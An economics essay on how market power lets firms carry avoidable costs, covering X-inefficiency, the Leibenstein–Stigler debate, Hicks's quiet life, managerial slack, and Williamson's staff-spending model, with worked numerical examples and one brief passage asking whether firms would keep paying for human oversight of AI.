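# Market Power, Managerial Slack and X-Inefficiency: When Firms Can Afford Costs That Competition Would Remove

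## Market power, profit and the pressure to cut costs

Market power is a firm's ability to keep its price above cost without losing most of its customers. Nearly every firm has a little of it. The only pharmacy in a village has more, and the owner of a drug patent has more still. Economists have mostly studied how market power affects prices. When prices exceed costs, people buy less, and some who would have paid what the product costs to make go without it. Economists call that loss allocative inefficiency. Market power can also change what happens inside the firm. A company that no rival can undercut may keep overstaffed offices or badly negotiated supply contracts for years, because nothing forces it to cut those costs.

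### Price, cost and the room for waste

The markup is the ratio of price to marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit. Syverson (2024), in *Markups and Markdowns*, treats it as the most direct measure of market power. A profit-seeking firm's markup depends on how readily its customers leave when it raises its price. If the firm loses η percent of its sales when it raises its price by 1 percent, η is the elasticity of the demand it faces, and its most profitable markup is η/(η − 1). An elasticity of 5, for example, gives a markup of 1.25. In the limiting case of perfect competition, every customer would leave at the slightest price increase, so η is infinite, the markup is 1, and price equals marginal cost.

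Suppose a firm sells its product at 100 and could make each unit for as little as 80. At that cost, its markup is 1.25 and it earns 20 per unit. The 20 is a rent, meaning income above what it takes to keep a firm, manager or worker in its present activity. The 80 already includes an ordinary return on the owners' money, so they would stay in business without the extra 20. The firm can therefore waste up to 20 per unit without losing money. If its costs drift up to 95, it still reports a profit of 5 per unit.

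A firm in a competitive market can't sustain such high costs. If rivals make the same product for 80 and sell it for 80, a firm with costs of 95 can either charge 95 and sell nothing or charge 80 and lose 15 on each unit. *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?* (Giroud and Mueller, 2009) quotes the economist F. M. Scherer's condition for long-run survival: "Profits must be nonnegative." Both firms must meet this condition, but the firm with market power can do so with costs a quarter above the minimum.

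This arithmetic is too simple for firms with large fixed costs, such as research or a rail network, which do not grow with each unit sold. If fixed costs are 12 per unit at the firm's present sales, its full cost is 92 per unit. It can then waste only 8 per unit before making a loss, although its markup is still 1.25. Syverson shows that the markup equals ν/(1 − s), where ν is average cost divided by marginal cost and s is profit as a share of revenue. Here that is 1.15/0.92, or 1.25.

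The economists De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger estimated that the average markup of listed US firms rose from 1.21 in 1980 to 1.61 in 2016. Syverson (2019), in *Macroeconomics and Market Power*, calculated that if the ratio of average to marginal cost had not changed, this would imply profits of at least 25 percent of revenue, or about half of all value added, which is more than the entire income of capital. Part of the rise therefore probably covers larger fixed costs, and a software company with a very high markup may have much less to waste than the markup suggests. The median firm's markup also hardly changed over the period, so any extra room for waste seems to be limited to a minority of firms.

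### The Lerner index and the HHI

The Lerner index is the same gap, price minus marginal cost, divided by price. For the firm above, it is (100 − 80)/100, or 0.2. The index is zero under perfect competition and approaches 1 as marginal cost becomes negligible.

Researchers can seldom observe marginal cost, so they use substitutes such as average variable cost. The index is also misleading for studying waste because it uses the cost a firm actually incurs. If slack raises marginal cost to 95 and the price stays at 100, the index falls to 0.05, and a badly run monopoly looks like a firm facing fierce competition.

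The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squared market shares in an industry, so calculating it requires no cost data. Four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent give 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000, and a single seller gives 10,000. The US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the federal merger guidelines, classifies a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. A market with five equal firms is above that threshold, at 2,000, but one with six is below it, at 1,667. Many researchers write shares as fractions, which turns 3,000 into 0.30.

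The standard Cournot model, in which firms sell an identical product and each decides how much to make, links the two indexes. Each firm's Lerner index equals its market share divided by the elasticity of demand for the whole market. The market's average Lerner index, weighted by market share, therefore equals the HHI divided by that elasticity. With an HHI of 0.30 and an elasticity of 1.5, the average is 0.2. For a given elasticity, a more concentrated market has more market power in this model.

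### Large firms that earned their size, and rivals who have not arrived

Other models reverse the relationship. In one that Syverson works through, firms with different costs sell slightly different versions of a product, and a single parameter measures how reluctant customers are to switch between them. When switching gets easier, the highest-cost producers drop out because they can no longer cover their costs, and sales move toward the lowest-cost ones. If the parameter falls to an eighth of its old value, the highest cost at which a firm can survive halves, and so does the average margin. Concentration rises because competition has become harsher. The surviving firms' average profit also rises, because they sell so much more. Scores of empirical studies have found this kind of shift toward larger, lower-cost producers, so an HHI alone does not show whether competition has increased or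 decreased.

The older version of the argument comes from Harold Demsetz, an economist at UCLA. According to the Fraser Institute's *Does the High Market Share of a Few Companies Imply Market Power?* (2023), he started from a remark that General Motors was the only company making money in the car industry. If concentration itself produced the profits, the smaller carmakers should have shared in them. In 1973 Demsetz reported that large firms had lower costs than their smaller competitors in concentrated industries, but not in unconcentrated ones. In 1977 Sam Peltzman reported that concentration was associated with higher prices and, much more strongly, with lower average costs. The Fraser Institute, a free-market think tank, presents this work as overturning the earlier view that concentration signals weak competition, but the higher prices Peltzman found still point to some market power.

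I would not conclude from this that large firms have no waste, because a firm's costs can be lower than those of all its rivals and still be higher than necessary.

Suppose rivals cannot make the product for less than 100 per unit and the leader could make it for 80. The leader can charge just under 100 and take most of the market even if it spends 90 per unit, wasting 10.

A high HHI can also mislead because a lone seller may keep its price and costs down for fear of potential rivals. *Contestable Markets* (Baumol, 1982) analysed markets that firms can enter on equal terms and leave without losing their investment. If the incumbent charges 100 for something that costs 80, a newcomer can sell at 99, collect the profit, and leave before the incumbent reacts. Waste attracts newcomers just as profit does. Baumol therefore concluded that such a market has no lasting inefficiency of any kind,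 including X-inefficiency. This is Harvey Leibenstein's term for the gap between a firm's actual cost and the lowest cost at which it could make the same output.

Baumol offered this as a benchmark and said that real markets rarely if ever meet it. An entrant usually has to spend money it cannot recover, and the incumbent can cut its price the day the entrant opens. Airlines come closer than most industries because planes can move between routes. Goolsbee and Syverson, in *How do Incumbents Respond to the Threat of Entry?*, studied routes where Southwest Airlines had suddenly become likely to start flying. Incumbents cut fares on those routes, and over half of Southwest's total effect on their fares came before its first flight. *Network Effects and Incumbent Response to Entry Threats* (2025), which uses data from 1999 to 2022, finds cuts of 6 to 8 percent before entry and 16 to 18 percent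 after it. The threat still matters in the newer data, but the larger cuts come once Southwest is flying. Lower fares also don't show that costs have fallen, because an airline can cut fares by accepting a smaller margin without removing any waste.

### Who can press a manager

This does not explain why a firm with 20 to spare would waste it. An owner who runs her own monopoly keeps all the money she saves by cutting costs, so she has as much reason to cut them as anyone. Market power lets a firm afford waste, but someone must still want the waste or at least tolerate it.

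In most large companies, shareholders own the firm and hired managers with few shares run it, which economists call the separation of ownership and control. Suppose a firm makes and sells a million units a year at a cost of 95 each when it could make them for 80. The waste costs shareholders 15 million a year. A chief executive with 0.1 percent of the shares bears 15,000 of that, and avoids having to close a plant or fight a union. Shareholders see the cost of 95 and a profit, but cannot easily learn that 80 was possible. Managerial slack is avoidable cost or forgone profit that persists because managers are not under pressure to remove it. Giroud and Mueller trace the idea to Adam Smith, who called monopoly "a great enemy to good management". John Hicks later called the idea the quiet life.

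Product market competition limits slack, whatever managers prefer, because customers can switch to a rival. If a firm charges 100 for a product it could make for 80, it can waste up to 20 per unit without making a loss. If a rival starts selling at 85 and the firm has to match that price, it can waste only 5.

Investors can press a firm to cut costs even when its customers have no other supplier. Shareholders can replace the board, and an outsider can buy the company. A firm that earns 5 per unit but could earn 20 is worth more to a buyer willing to cut its costs than to its present owners. Buying companies for this reason is called the market for corporate control.

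Debt can limit waste without lenders having to judge the managers, because the firm must pay interest however it is run. If the firm borrows to pay its owners a large dividend and owes interest of 12 per unit, it can waste only 8 per unit before it defaults and its creditors can close it.

Dryden, Nickell and Nicolitsas (1996), in *What makes firms perform well?*, studied how competition, debt and shareholder control relate to productivity in about 580 British manufacturing companies. Productivity grew faster in firms that earned smaller rents, in firms that spent more of their cash flow on interest, and in firms with a dominant outside shareholder from the financial sector. They also found some evidence that debt and a strong shareholder can substitute for competition. These are associations and may not be causal, since a firm that expects to improve may find it easier to borrow. But if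 debt and a strong shareholder do substitute for competition, a dominant firm with a demanding owner may have little slack, and its market share will be a poor guide to which costs it keeps.

### Selection and effort

Competition can lower an industry's average cost without making any firm more efficient. Suppose an industry has four plants of equal size, two with unit costs of 80 and two with unit costs of 100, and the price falls from 100 to 90. If the two high-cost plants close, the industry's average cost falls from 90 to 80 through what economists call the selection effect. If those plants instead cut their costs to 80 and survive, the average falls by the same amount through the effort effect.

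Backus (2020), in *Why Is Productivity Correlated with Competition?*, tried to separate selection from the effort effect, which he calls the treatment effect, in the US ready-mix concrete industry. Concrete starts to harden in the truck, so plants compete only with others nearby, which leaves hundreds of separate markets to compare. The census also recorded output in cubic yards, so high prices could not be mistaken for high productivity. If selection explained the link between competition and productivity, competition should mainly remove the least productive plants. Backus found no sign of this, even though about a third of plants disappeared between one five-year census and the next. Plants in more competitive markets were instead more productive because of what happened inside them.

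Imahie, Nishida and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Cartels on Productivity*, reached the same conclusion by following markets over time. Japanese law lets concrete producers form regional cartels, and many of those in Hokkaido collapsed. Plant productivity then rose by 14.3 to 19 percent on average, with the largest improvements at the plants that had been least productive. Almost all of the market-level gain came from within plants. Both studies concern one simple product, and selection may matter more in industries where firms differ more widely.

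Stronger competition can remove a cost that market power had protected, either by driving the firm out of business (selection) or by pressing its managers to cut costs (the effort effect). In the second case, the firm survives and its managers choose what to cut, which may include things that other people valued.

Human oversight of AI, meaning paid work by people who review, approve, correct or can halt what an AI system does, could be one of those things. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect companies that maintain strict oversight to fall behind those that hand substantial control to AI systems, and possibly to become uncompetitive. That prediction depends on rivals being able to take their customers. A firm that sells a unit for 100 and could produce it for 80 can spend 10 per unit on human reviewers and still make a profit, just as it could spend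 10 on idle staff. The arithmetic doesn't show whether its managers would choose to, or whether its owners and lenders would let them. Which costs does market power let firms keep, for how long, and is human oversight of AI one of them?

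## Leibenstein's X-inefficiency and Stigler's objection

Harvey Leibenstein introduced X-inefficiency in 1966, when economists kept finding that monopoly did very little harm. Their estimates covered only allocative inefficiency, the loss from purchases that high prices prevent. Leibenstein argued that firms probably waste far more by letting their own costs rise. Ten years later, George Stigler replied that this waste does not exist. He argued that a firm with high costs is either paying for something that somebody in it wants or lacks knowledge that would be expensive to get.

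### The triangle and the rectangle

In *Allocative Efficiency vs. "X-Efficiency"*, Leibenstein (1966) collected seven estimates of allocative loss. Arnold Harberger had put the loss from monopoly in the United States at 0.07 percent of national product, and David Schwartzman at 0.01 percent. The estimates for tariffs ran from 0.0075 percent for a group of Latin American countries to an upper limit of 1 percent for Britain. Leibenstein thought a month's economic growth would make up the loss in all but one of the cases he considered. He discounted a much larger figure for Chile, 9 to 15 percent, because Harberger had based it on personal impressions and deliberately extreme assumptions.

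He used an example to show why the numbers come out so small. Suppose monopolized industries produce half of a country's output, their prices are 20 percent above the competitive level, and the elasticity of demand is 1.5. Customers then buy 30 percent less from them. Most of the value of those missing purchases isn't lost, because the labor and materials go into making something else. The loss on each missing unit is only the difference between what the customer would have paid and what the unit costs to make. It ranges from nearly 20 percent, for customers whom the monopoly price only just drives away, to zero for those who would barely have paid the competitive price. On a demand diagram these losses form a triangle, so the total is half the price gap times the quantity gap, times the share of output affected:

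½ × 0.20 × 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.015, or 1.5 percent of national output.

Leibenstein called these assumptions enormous. Estimates at the time put monopoly prices only about 8 percent above competitive ones. A smaller price gap drives away fewer customers, so the loss shrinks with the square of the gap. With an 8 percent gap, the loss is ½ × 0.08 × 0.12 × 0.5, or 0.24 percent.

If the same firms also let their costs rise 5 percent above the minimum, they pay the extra cost on every unit they make, so the loss on the diagram is a rectangle as wide as their whole output. For firms that make half of national output, the loss is 0.05 × 0.5, or 2.5 percent, before adjusting for the 30 percent drop in their output. The adjustment lowers it to 1.75 percent, which is still more than the triangle. With the more realistic price gap of 8 percent, the rectangle is 2.2 percent and the triangle 0.24 percent,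 so the loss from waste is about nine times the loss from high prices.

In Leibenstein's own, more cautious comparison, a country loses 0.1 percent of its output if a third of its industries are monopolized and their costs are 0.3 percent too high. That is already as much as many estimates of the allocative loss from monopoly. He thought managers could quite possibly cut costs by more than 0.3 percent if they had to.

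The comparison treats the whole rectangle as a loss. If part of the extra 5 percent is wages above what the firm needs to pay, that part moves from owners to workers and leaves the country no poorer. Stigler's objection applies the same reasoning to the benefit people get from working less hard.

### The evidence from factories

Leibenstein (1982) recalled in *This Week's Citation Classic* that he and a research assistant found his evidence in reports that economists usually ignored, written by management consultants and technical aid teams around the world. The reports described managers who had heard about apparently costless improvements but never made them.

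Much of the evidence came from the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, which sent productivity missions to factories in Asia and Israel. The missions rearranged plant layouts, changed how workers handled materials, or introduced payment by results, without additional capital. Labor cost per unit fell by 50 percent in a Burmese operation that molded railroad brake shoes, by 43 percent in Israeli refrigerator assembly and by 5 percent in Thai cigarette making. Leibenstein noted that the reductions were frequently above 25 percent. Labor cost fell by more than that in 16 of the 26 operations for which his table gives a single figure.

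These figures cover labor, and in many cases plant and equipment, but not materials. In a factory where labor makes up a fifth of total cost, a 30 percent saving on labor alone lowers total cost by 6 percent, which is still twenty times the 0.3 percent in his comparison.

Two oil refineries in Egypt stood less than half a mile apart. For many years, labor productivity at one was nearly double that at the other. The worse refinery then began to improve spectacularly under completely new managers, with the same workers. Leibenstein asked why the owners had not changed the management earlier, and suggested that they might have done so if they had a strong enough reason.

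When mission members returned to some factories in India and Pakistan after a year or more, they found that managers had dropped techniques that had worked and gone back to their old methods. In other plants, managers kept an improved method in one department but never tried it in others. Lack of knowledge can't easily explain this, since the missions had already shown these managers what to do.

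The evidence has serious gaps, and Leibenstein admitted several of them. He called the evidence spotty and wrote, "Representativeness has not been established." Some of the improvements involved more inputs, and chance may account for others. He saw no sign that the missions had picked factories where they expected large savings, but a factory that accepts outside advisers may differ from one that doesn't.

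More importantly for the question of market power, the mission results do not compare monopolies with competitive firms. They suggest that many factories had avoidable costs, but not that a lack of competition caused them. Leibenstein relied on scattered observations for that link. One study of British firms, for example, found that over 40 percent of their investments in innovation were responses to direct competition or to the example of other firms. Comparisons like the one Backus made between concrete markets came decades later.

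### Why the same inputs produce different amounts

Textbook theory assumes that a given quantity of labor, machines and materials yields a known maximum output, and that firms achieve it. Leibenstein gave four reasons why they may not:

- Employment contracts are incomplete. They usually specify the pay, but leave much of the work to custom, authority and the employee's own judgment.
- Firms cannot buy every input on a market. Good management is hard to recognize before hiring it, and in some countries access to finance depends on family connections.
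- Nobody fully knows the production function, the relation between inputs and the most they can produce. A firm may know what its present arrangement yields but not what a different one would yield.
- Competing firms depend on one another and face uncertainty, so they tacitly cooperate in some respects and copy each other's techniques.

The last reason is missing from the list in Leibenstein's conclusion, although it bears most directly on competition. His model of an industry shows how waste could survive even among many small firms. Each firm adjusts its effort in response to the industry's average unit cost in the previous period. In a numerical version, each firm could produce for 80 per unit, but its actual cost is 45 plus half of last period's average. If the average starts at 100, it falls to 95, then to 92.5, and eventually settles at 90. Every firm then wastes 10 per unit, and none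 feels pressure to cut costs because its rivals waste just as much. This lasts only as long as no firm produces for 80 and expands at the others' expense.

Leibenstein later focused more on individuals than on firms. In his chapter of *Time, Uncertainty, and Disequilibrium* (1979), he treated effort as something employees partly choose. They decide which activities to carry out, how fast, how well and in what order. Some combinations of these choices would minimize the firm's costs, but an employee has no particular reason to pick one of them, especially if her interests differ from the owners'. He also thought waste grows unless managers keep fighting it, because employees gradually discover which rules nobody enforces.

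Leibenstein used the term "inert area" for a range of situations in which a person does not move to a better position because the move is too unpleasant. Suppose a manager would gain 3 from reorganizing her department, but the upheaval would cause her 5 in discomfort, so she leaves it as it is. If a new rival puts her job at risk and the gain rises to 4, she still does nothing, but if it rises to 6, she reorganizes. A firm's costs may therefore stay the same through several small increases in competition and then fall sharply after a large one.

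### Technical inefficiency, allocative inefficiency and ignorance

A firm is technically inefficient if it could make more with the inputs it has. Leibenstein's dictionary entry *X-Efficiency* (2018 edition) describes X-inefficiency as a similar concept. He gave it a different name because he saw nothing technical about its main causes and found terms such as "motivational inefficiency" too narrow. Peped's *What is X efficiency?* repeats the explanation that the X comes from *War and Peace*, where Tolstoy used it for the unknown factor in an army's performance.

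X-inefficiency, defined as the excess of actual over minimum cost, is also somewhat broader than technical inefficiency. A firm that gets the most out of its machines but overpays for them is technically efficient, but its costs are still above the minimum.

A monopoly that produces at the lowest possible cost of 80 and charges 100 has allocative inefficiency but no X-inefficiency. It wastes nothing in production, but it drives away customers who would have paid 90. If slack raises its cost to 95 and its price stays at 100, it drives away the same customers and also wastes 15 per unit, which is X-inefficiency.

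Ignorance is hard to separate from low motivation. A manager who has never heard of a better method may be doing the best she can with what she knows, but ignorance doesn't explain why a manager who has seen the method work would go back to the old one. In his 1966 paper, however, Leibenstein wrote that people often have only a vague sense that useful knowledge exists, and look for it only when they have a strong enough incentive. In such a case, low motivation causes the ignorance.

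### Stigler's objection

Stigler replied in 1976 with *The Xistence of X-Efficiency*, which assumes that people pursue their own aims as well as they can, and that output is only one of those aims. Someone who could produce more by working harder, but doesn't, presumably prefers the leisure. The Austrian-school economist Israel Kirzner explained in a comment on Leibenstein's 1979 chapter that a critic can call this inefficient only by ignoring some of what that person wants.

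Stigler applied the same reasoning to firms. A firm might get more out of its workers through closer supervision or a different pay scheme, but these cost money and may make the work less attractive. He treated choosing between ways of motivating workers as choosing between technologies. An observer who sees only that one method yields less output doesn't know enough to call it wasteful.

Koskela, Ballard and Bølviken (2023), in *Waste*, describe how Stigler used two farmers to explain why firms that seem to have the same inputs can produce different amounts. One farmer harvests 100 tons and the other 80 from similar land with similar equipment. For Stigler, each produces the most he can with what he has, including what he knows, so the 20-ton gap reflects a difference in some input, such as knowledge of farming. Acquiring that knowledge takes time and money, so the second farmer may be right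 not to acquire it.

The remaining possible explanations for waste are that plans rested on wrong predictions or that people do not maximize anything. Stigler regarded the first as error, and said economists had no theory of error. The second would require a theory of nonmaximizing behavior, which he called a leap into the unknown. He concluded that until someone produced such a theory, "waste is not a useful economic concept."

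Leibenstein's account of people's motives partly supports Stigler. In the conclusion of the 1966 paper, he wrote that people under little competitive pressure put in less effort in exchange for less stress and better personal relations. The value they place on these benefits must be subtracted from the rectangle. In the example with a 20 percent price gap, the rectangle was 1.75 percent of national output. If the benefits were worth 1 percent of national output to managers and workers, the net loss would be 0.75 percent, or half the triangle. The claim that X-inefficiency matters more than allocative inefficiency therefore depends on how much people inside firms value these benefits, which Leibenstein did not measure.

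Stigler's argument is most convincing when the same person owns and runs the firm. An owner who accepts higher costs to avoid a fight with the union is spending her own money, while a hired chief executive is mostly spending the shareholders'. Suppose avoiding the fight is worth 1 million to the executive and costs the shareholders 15 million. Avoiding it is the best choice for him, but if the shareholders paid him 2 million to have the fight, both he and they would be better off.

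Stigler could answer that such a bargain is expensive to arrange. The shareholders would have to find out that the saving is possible and check that the executive had made it. If that would cost them 20 million, they are right to leave things alone, but if it would cost 1 million, their failure to act needs another explanation. Without knowing these costs, we cannot tell whether the outcome is efficient or wasteful.

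### Leibenstein's reply and later assessments

In *X-Inefficiency Xists*, Leibenstein (1978) interpreted Stigler as claiming that X-inefficiency is really ignorance and mistakes, and that firms minimize costs even when they choose different techniques in similar circumstances. He rejected both claims, arguing that X-inefficiency results from incomplete contracts, employees' discretion over their effort, and non-maximizing behavior, not from errors or a lack of information.

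Leibenstein had already called the problem "partially semantic" in a 1976 book that Kirzner quotes. An economist can define utility so broadly that everything people do maximizes it, but then the claim that people maximize utility doesn't predict what they will do. This is a fair criticism of Stigler's first premise. If a manager works hard, the economist can say she likes money, and if she doesn't, that she likes leisure. The premise becomes informative only when it comes with a prediction, such as that she will take less leisure when it means giving up more pay.

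Leibenstein's inert areas have a similar weakness. The manager who would gain 3 from a reorganization but lose 5 in discomfort seems right to reject it. Leibenstein said that a true maximizer would have no such inertial costs, but he didn't explain why an economist should count the effort of working and not the discomfort of changing. In 1983, Louis De Alessi, an economist who studied property rights, argued more broadly that economists can use property rights and the costs of making and enforcing agreements to explain the behavior Leibenstein described, while still assuming that individuals maximize utility.

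Kirzner accepted Stigler's point about effort but thought that real errors exist. A buyer may pay 100 for a part while another supplier's quotation for 80 lies unread on her desk. She overlooked the quotation rather than deciding that it would take too long to read, and she gets nothing in return for the extra 20. Koskela and his coauthors, who work on production management, objected that Stigler looked only at decisions, whereas much waste arises while people carry them out. They also noted that Stigler offered no evidence on how much waste there is.

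Stigler mostly won the argument within economics. Perelman (2011), in *Retrospectives*, a history of the idea, attributed his success to "brilliance and bluster". Freedman (2002), in *The xistence of definitional economics*, concluded that the two men had conflicting agendas and largely talked at cross purposes. That seems right, since Leibenstein wanted to know why one factory produces much more than another with similar equipment, while Stigler was defending the assumption that people maximize. A hired manager can rationally choose to put in little effort and still leave the firm's costs above the minimum.

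Roger Frantz, whom Leibenstein asked in 1982 to survey the evidence, has been the most persistent defender of X-inefficiency. In *Letter to the Editor from Roger Frantz*, Frantz (2012) objected to Perelman's emphasis on the spotty evidence of 1966. He counted 37 studies consistent with X-inefficiency from the early 1970s to 1986, 55 from 1987 to 1996, and over 100 from 1997 to 2011. In *Harvey Leibenstein, and an anomaly called X-Efficiency* (Frantz, 2018), the total was about 300, with firms on average about 20 percent short of estimated best practice.

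The number of studies does not settle the dispute. Frantz acknowledged that they rarely tested the psychological causes. Researchers usually took an industry where deregulation or new competitors had increased the pressure on firms, and checked whether those firms moved closer to best practice. They counted any such improvement as support for Leibenstein, but Stigler's theory predicts it too. When a rival arrives, a manager may lose her job if she takes life easy, so she chooses to work harder.

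### What evidence could decide

Researchers therefore don't have to decide between Leibenstein and Stigler to find out whether costs fall when competition increases. They need to compare the same firms before and after the increase, and rule out new equipment, cheaper materials and lower quality as the reason for any fall in costs. The answer matters to customers and owners even if every manager was already maximizing her utility.

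When a factory cuts its unit cost from 95 to 80 with the same staff, researchers can't tell whether society gains without also knowing whether people work longer hours, have more accidents or quit more often. Leibenstein reported one case that looks like a gain. At a textile mill in Lyallpur, Pakistan, better labor relations raised productivity by 30 percent, and a fifth fewer workers left. If the higher productivity had made workers less comfortable, more of them would probably have left.

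What a firm does after the pressure ends can help identify what kept its costs high. If the obstacle was the discomfort of changing, or not knowing a better method, a firm that has been forced to improve should stay improved, because it has already made the change and learned the method. If the new method takes continuous effort, managers have a reason to drop it as soon as they can. The factories that went back to their old methods after the missions left fit the second explanation better. In firms like those, a brief period of competition would not lower costs permanently.

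## The quiet life and other uses managers make of spare profit

Managers who let costs rise may be getting something in return. In 1935, the British economist John Hicks thought that monopolists mostly wanted an easy life. Later writers suggested that managers wanted larger sales, faster growth, bigger staffs or peace between departments. A manager who wants ease does less, but one who wants to run a bigger company may work very hard.

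### Hicks and the last bit of profit

Hicks made his argument in a few sentences of a survey of monopoly theory, and Alchian and Kessel (1962) quote the passage at length in *Competition, Monopoly, and the Pursuit of Money*. He started from the fact that profit hardly changes near its maximum. Suppose a monopolist can make each unit for 80 and can sell q units at a price of 120 − q. Her profit is (40 − q)q, which peaks at 400 when she sells 20 units at 100. If she sells 18 units at 102, she earns 396. A 10 percent error in output costs her 1 percent of her profit, and a 20 percent error costs 4 percent, because the loss grows with the square of the error.

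Profit stays near its maximum over a wider range of outputs when the slopes of marginal revenue (the extra income from selling one more unit) and marginal cost are closer together.

Finding the exact peak of profit takes effort and worry, which Hicks called subjective costs. Suppose the monopolist sells 16 units. Moving to 18 would add 12 to her profit, and moving from 18 to 20 would add only 4. If she values avoiding the trouble at 5 for the first step and 10 for the second, she moves to 18 and stops there. Hicks thought that people in monopoly positions would often have sharply rising subjective costs, and concluded that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life."

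A competitive firm's profit curve is also flat at the top, but its owner has less freedom to stop short of the maximum. Machlup (1967) pointed out in *Theories of the Firm* that competition leaves a firm with a normal return at best, so anything below the maximum is a loss.

Hicks's argument is narrower than the phrase "quiet life" suggests. It concerns the choice of output and price, where small errors reduce profit only slightly. Even a little waste in production reduces profit much more. If the monopolist lets her unit cost rise by 5 percent, from 80 to 84, and still sells 20 units at 100, her profit falls by a fifth, from 400 to 320. She would have to value her ease very highly to accept that. Hicks also offered no evidence that monopolists dislike effort more than other people do.

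Pradhan and Ray (2016), in *Rational Inefficiency*, add that Hicks took the monopolist's point of view. She gives up profit for ease, which she values more, so to her nothing is inefficient. Stigler made much the same argument about X-inefficiency forty years after Hicks.

### Why ease might be cheaper for a monopolist

Alchian and Kessel noticed that Hicks's conclusion does not follow from the theory he was surveying. The owner of a monopoly has as much reason to cut costs as any other owner, and if she runs it badly, someone who could earn more from it should offer to buy it. Managers of monopolies should therefore be no more easygoing than managers of other firms.

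Alchian and Kessel argued that monopolists often cannot keep all the profit they could earn. Regulators usually let American public utilities earn about 6 percent on their capital. Suppose a utility with capital of 1,000 could earn 90, but its regulator would cut its prices if it reported more than 60. Its managers can spend the other 30 on fine furniture, long vacations and agreeable colleagues, and the owners lose nothing. Alchian and Kessel thought large unregulated firms such as General Motors behaved similarly, because high profits might provoke an antitrust case.

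On this account, the comforts are safe only while potential profit is above the cap. If the utility's potential profit drops to 50, the owners pay for every remaining luxury and have a reason to remove it. Alchian and Kessel expected this to happen during inflation, when regulators were slow to approve higher prices. They also expected struggling railroads to promote less by seniority and to resist unions harder.

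Prejudice in hiring likewise costs an employer little if he could not have kept the money that hiring fairly would save. Alchian and Kessel tested this with a sample of 352 Harvard MBA graduates, 36 percent of whom were Jewish. Among the 74 who worked in transport, communications, utilities, finance, insurance or real estate, which they classed as relatively monopolized, fewer than 18 percent were Jewish. A share that low would occur by chance in fewer than one in 2,000 samples. But the comparison can't separate employers' choices from the graduates' own, and real estate is hardly a monopoly. In banking and insurance alone, 6 of 39 were Jewish, a similarly low share from a much smaller sample.

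### Sales, growth and side payments

William Baumol suggested that managers who face little competition maximize sales revenue once profit is satisfactory. In the monopoly above, a manager who wanted only profit would sell 20 units at 100, for revenue of 2,000, whatever profit the owners required. If the owners are content with a profit of 300, a manager who wants revenue can sell 30 units at 90, which raises revenue to 2,700. The spare profit goes to customers as a lower price, and unit cost stays at 80. If the owners insist on 375, she sells 25 units at 95.

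Machlup describes a variant in which managers maximize the growth of sales. This aim is partly self-limiting, because growth requires investment and profits pay for it. The economist Robin Marris also assumed that managers pursue growth, but he thought that fear of a takeover set the limit. Managers who spend too much on expansion depress the share price, and a buyer may acquire the company and dismiss them.

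Richard Cyert and James March doubted that a firm has a single aim. They described it as a coalition whose members bargain over production, inventory, sales, market share and profit. The sales department, for example, wants more stock in the warehouse than the finance department does. Managers keep the coalition together with side payments such as a larger budget or a better salary. Cyert and March used the term "organizational slack" for the part of these payments beyond what is needed to keep everyone in the firm. If an engineer would stay for 70,000 and earns 80,000, the difference is slack. It can arise without anyone planning it, because people bargain less hard over costs when there is plenty of money.

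### Williamson's model of staff spending

Oliver Williamson recalls learning this theory from Cyert while Cyert and March were finishing their book (quoted in Augier (2009), *Cyert, March and the Carnegie School*). His own model still assumed that people maximize, but it changed what they maximize. Managers like some of the firm's costs, above all spending on staff, because a large staff brings salary, status and power. Williamson (1972) called this "expense preference".

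In the full model, which Mujoo (2020), in *Williamson’s Model of Managerial Discretion*, sets out, managers also enjoy perks and investments of their own choosing. Without the perks, it reduces to a choice between two things:

maximize U(S, D), where D = π(S) − π₀ − T and D cannot be negative.

S is spending on staff, π(S) is the profit left after that spending, π₀ is the minimum profit the owners require, and T is tax. D is discretionary profit, which managers can invest as they like. If profit falls below the minimum, shareholders may dismiss the managers or a buyer may take over the company.

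Hiring staff raises profit up to a point, and a profit maximizer stops there. The manager in Williamson's model keeps hiring until another unit of staff spending would reduce discretionary profit by more than she is willing to give up.

Suppose spending S on staff brings in revenue of 20√S and there is no tax, so profit is 20√S − S. A profit maximizer spends 100 on staff and earns a profit of 100. Suppose instead that the manager's utility is S × D, where D is discretionary profit, the amount above the owners' minimum of 52. Utility is highest at √S = 13, the larger root of 30√S − 2S − 52 = 0. The manager therefore spends 169 on staff, leaving a profit of 91, of which 39 is discretionary.

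The table shows what she does when the owners ask for more and when a fall in demand cuts what the staff bring in from 20√S to 18√S.

| Situation | Staff spending | Profit | Discretionary profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners' minimum is 52 | 169 | 91 | 39 |
| Minimum rises to 88 | 121 | 99 | 11 |
| Minimum rises to 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Demand falls, minimum stays at 52 | 125 | 76 | 24 |

When owners raise the minimum profit they require, the manager cuts staff even though nothing has changed in the market. A profit maximizer would still spend 100, because it has no excess staff to cut. This difference makes the model testable. At a minimum of 100, the manager has no discretion left and behaves exactly as a profit maximizer would.

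When demand falls, both kinds of manager cut staff, but the one who values staff for its own sake cuts by 26 percent and the profit maximizer by 19 percent, from 100 to 81. The exact percentages depend on the formulas chosen here. Williamson observed that in some companies with volatile demand, white-collar employment varied more over the business cycle than blue-collar employment, as one would expect if part of the office staff was a luxury.

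The evidence for expense preference is mixed. Several early studies found it in American banks and similar institutions, but Mester's *Testing for expense preference behavior* (1989) applied a more general test to savings and loan associations and did not find it.

Williamson explains in *Microanalytic Business History* that he came to rely on the idea less after reading Alfred Chandler's history of how large American companies had reorganized into divisions. The head office of such a company compares the divisions' results and moves money to the more profitable ones, much as outside investors would. This puts pressure on the managers of a wasteful division, but less on the head office, whose own staff may be the largest luxury in the company.

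### Whose pay falls when the rents go

Researchers cannot observe managers' aims directly, but they can see who loses when competition removes a firm's rents. Until the 1970s, American states restricted where banks could operate, and only twelve let them open branches freely throughout the state. The other states lifted their restrictions at different times over the next 25 years. Black and Strahan (2001), in *The Division of Spoils*, used these differences in timing. They compared how wages changed for bank employees and for other workers in the same state, and then compared that difference with the one in states that had not deregulated. This removes the effects of national trends in banking and of anything that affected all workers in a state.

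Wages in banking fell after deregulation, by about 12 percent for men but only 3 percent for women. Because men's wages fell more, women's pay relative to men's rose by about 10 percent. A woman who had earned 70 cents for each dollar a man earned would now earn about 77.

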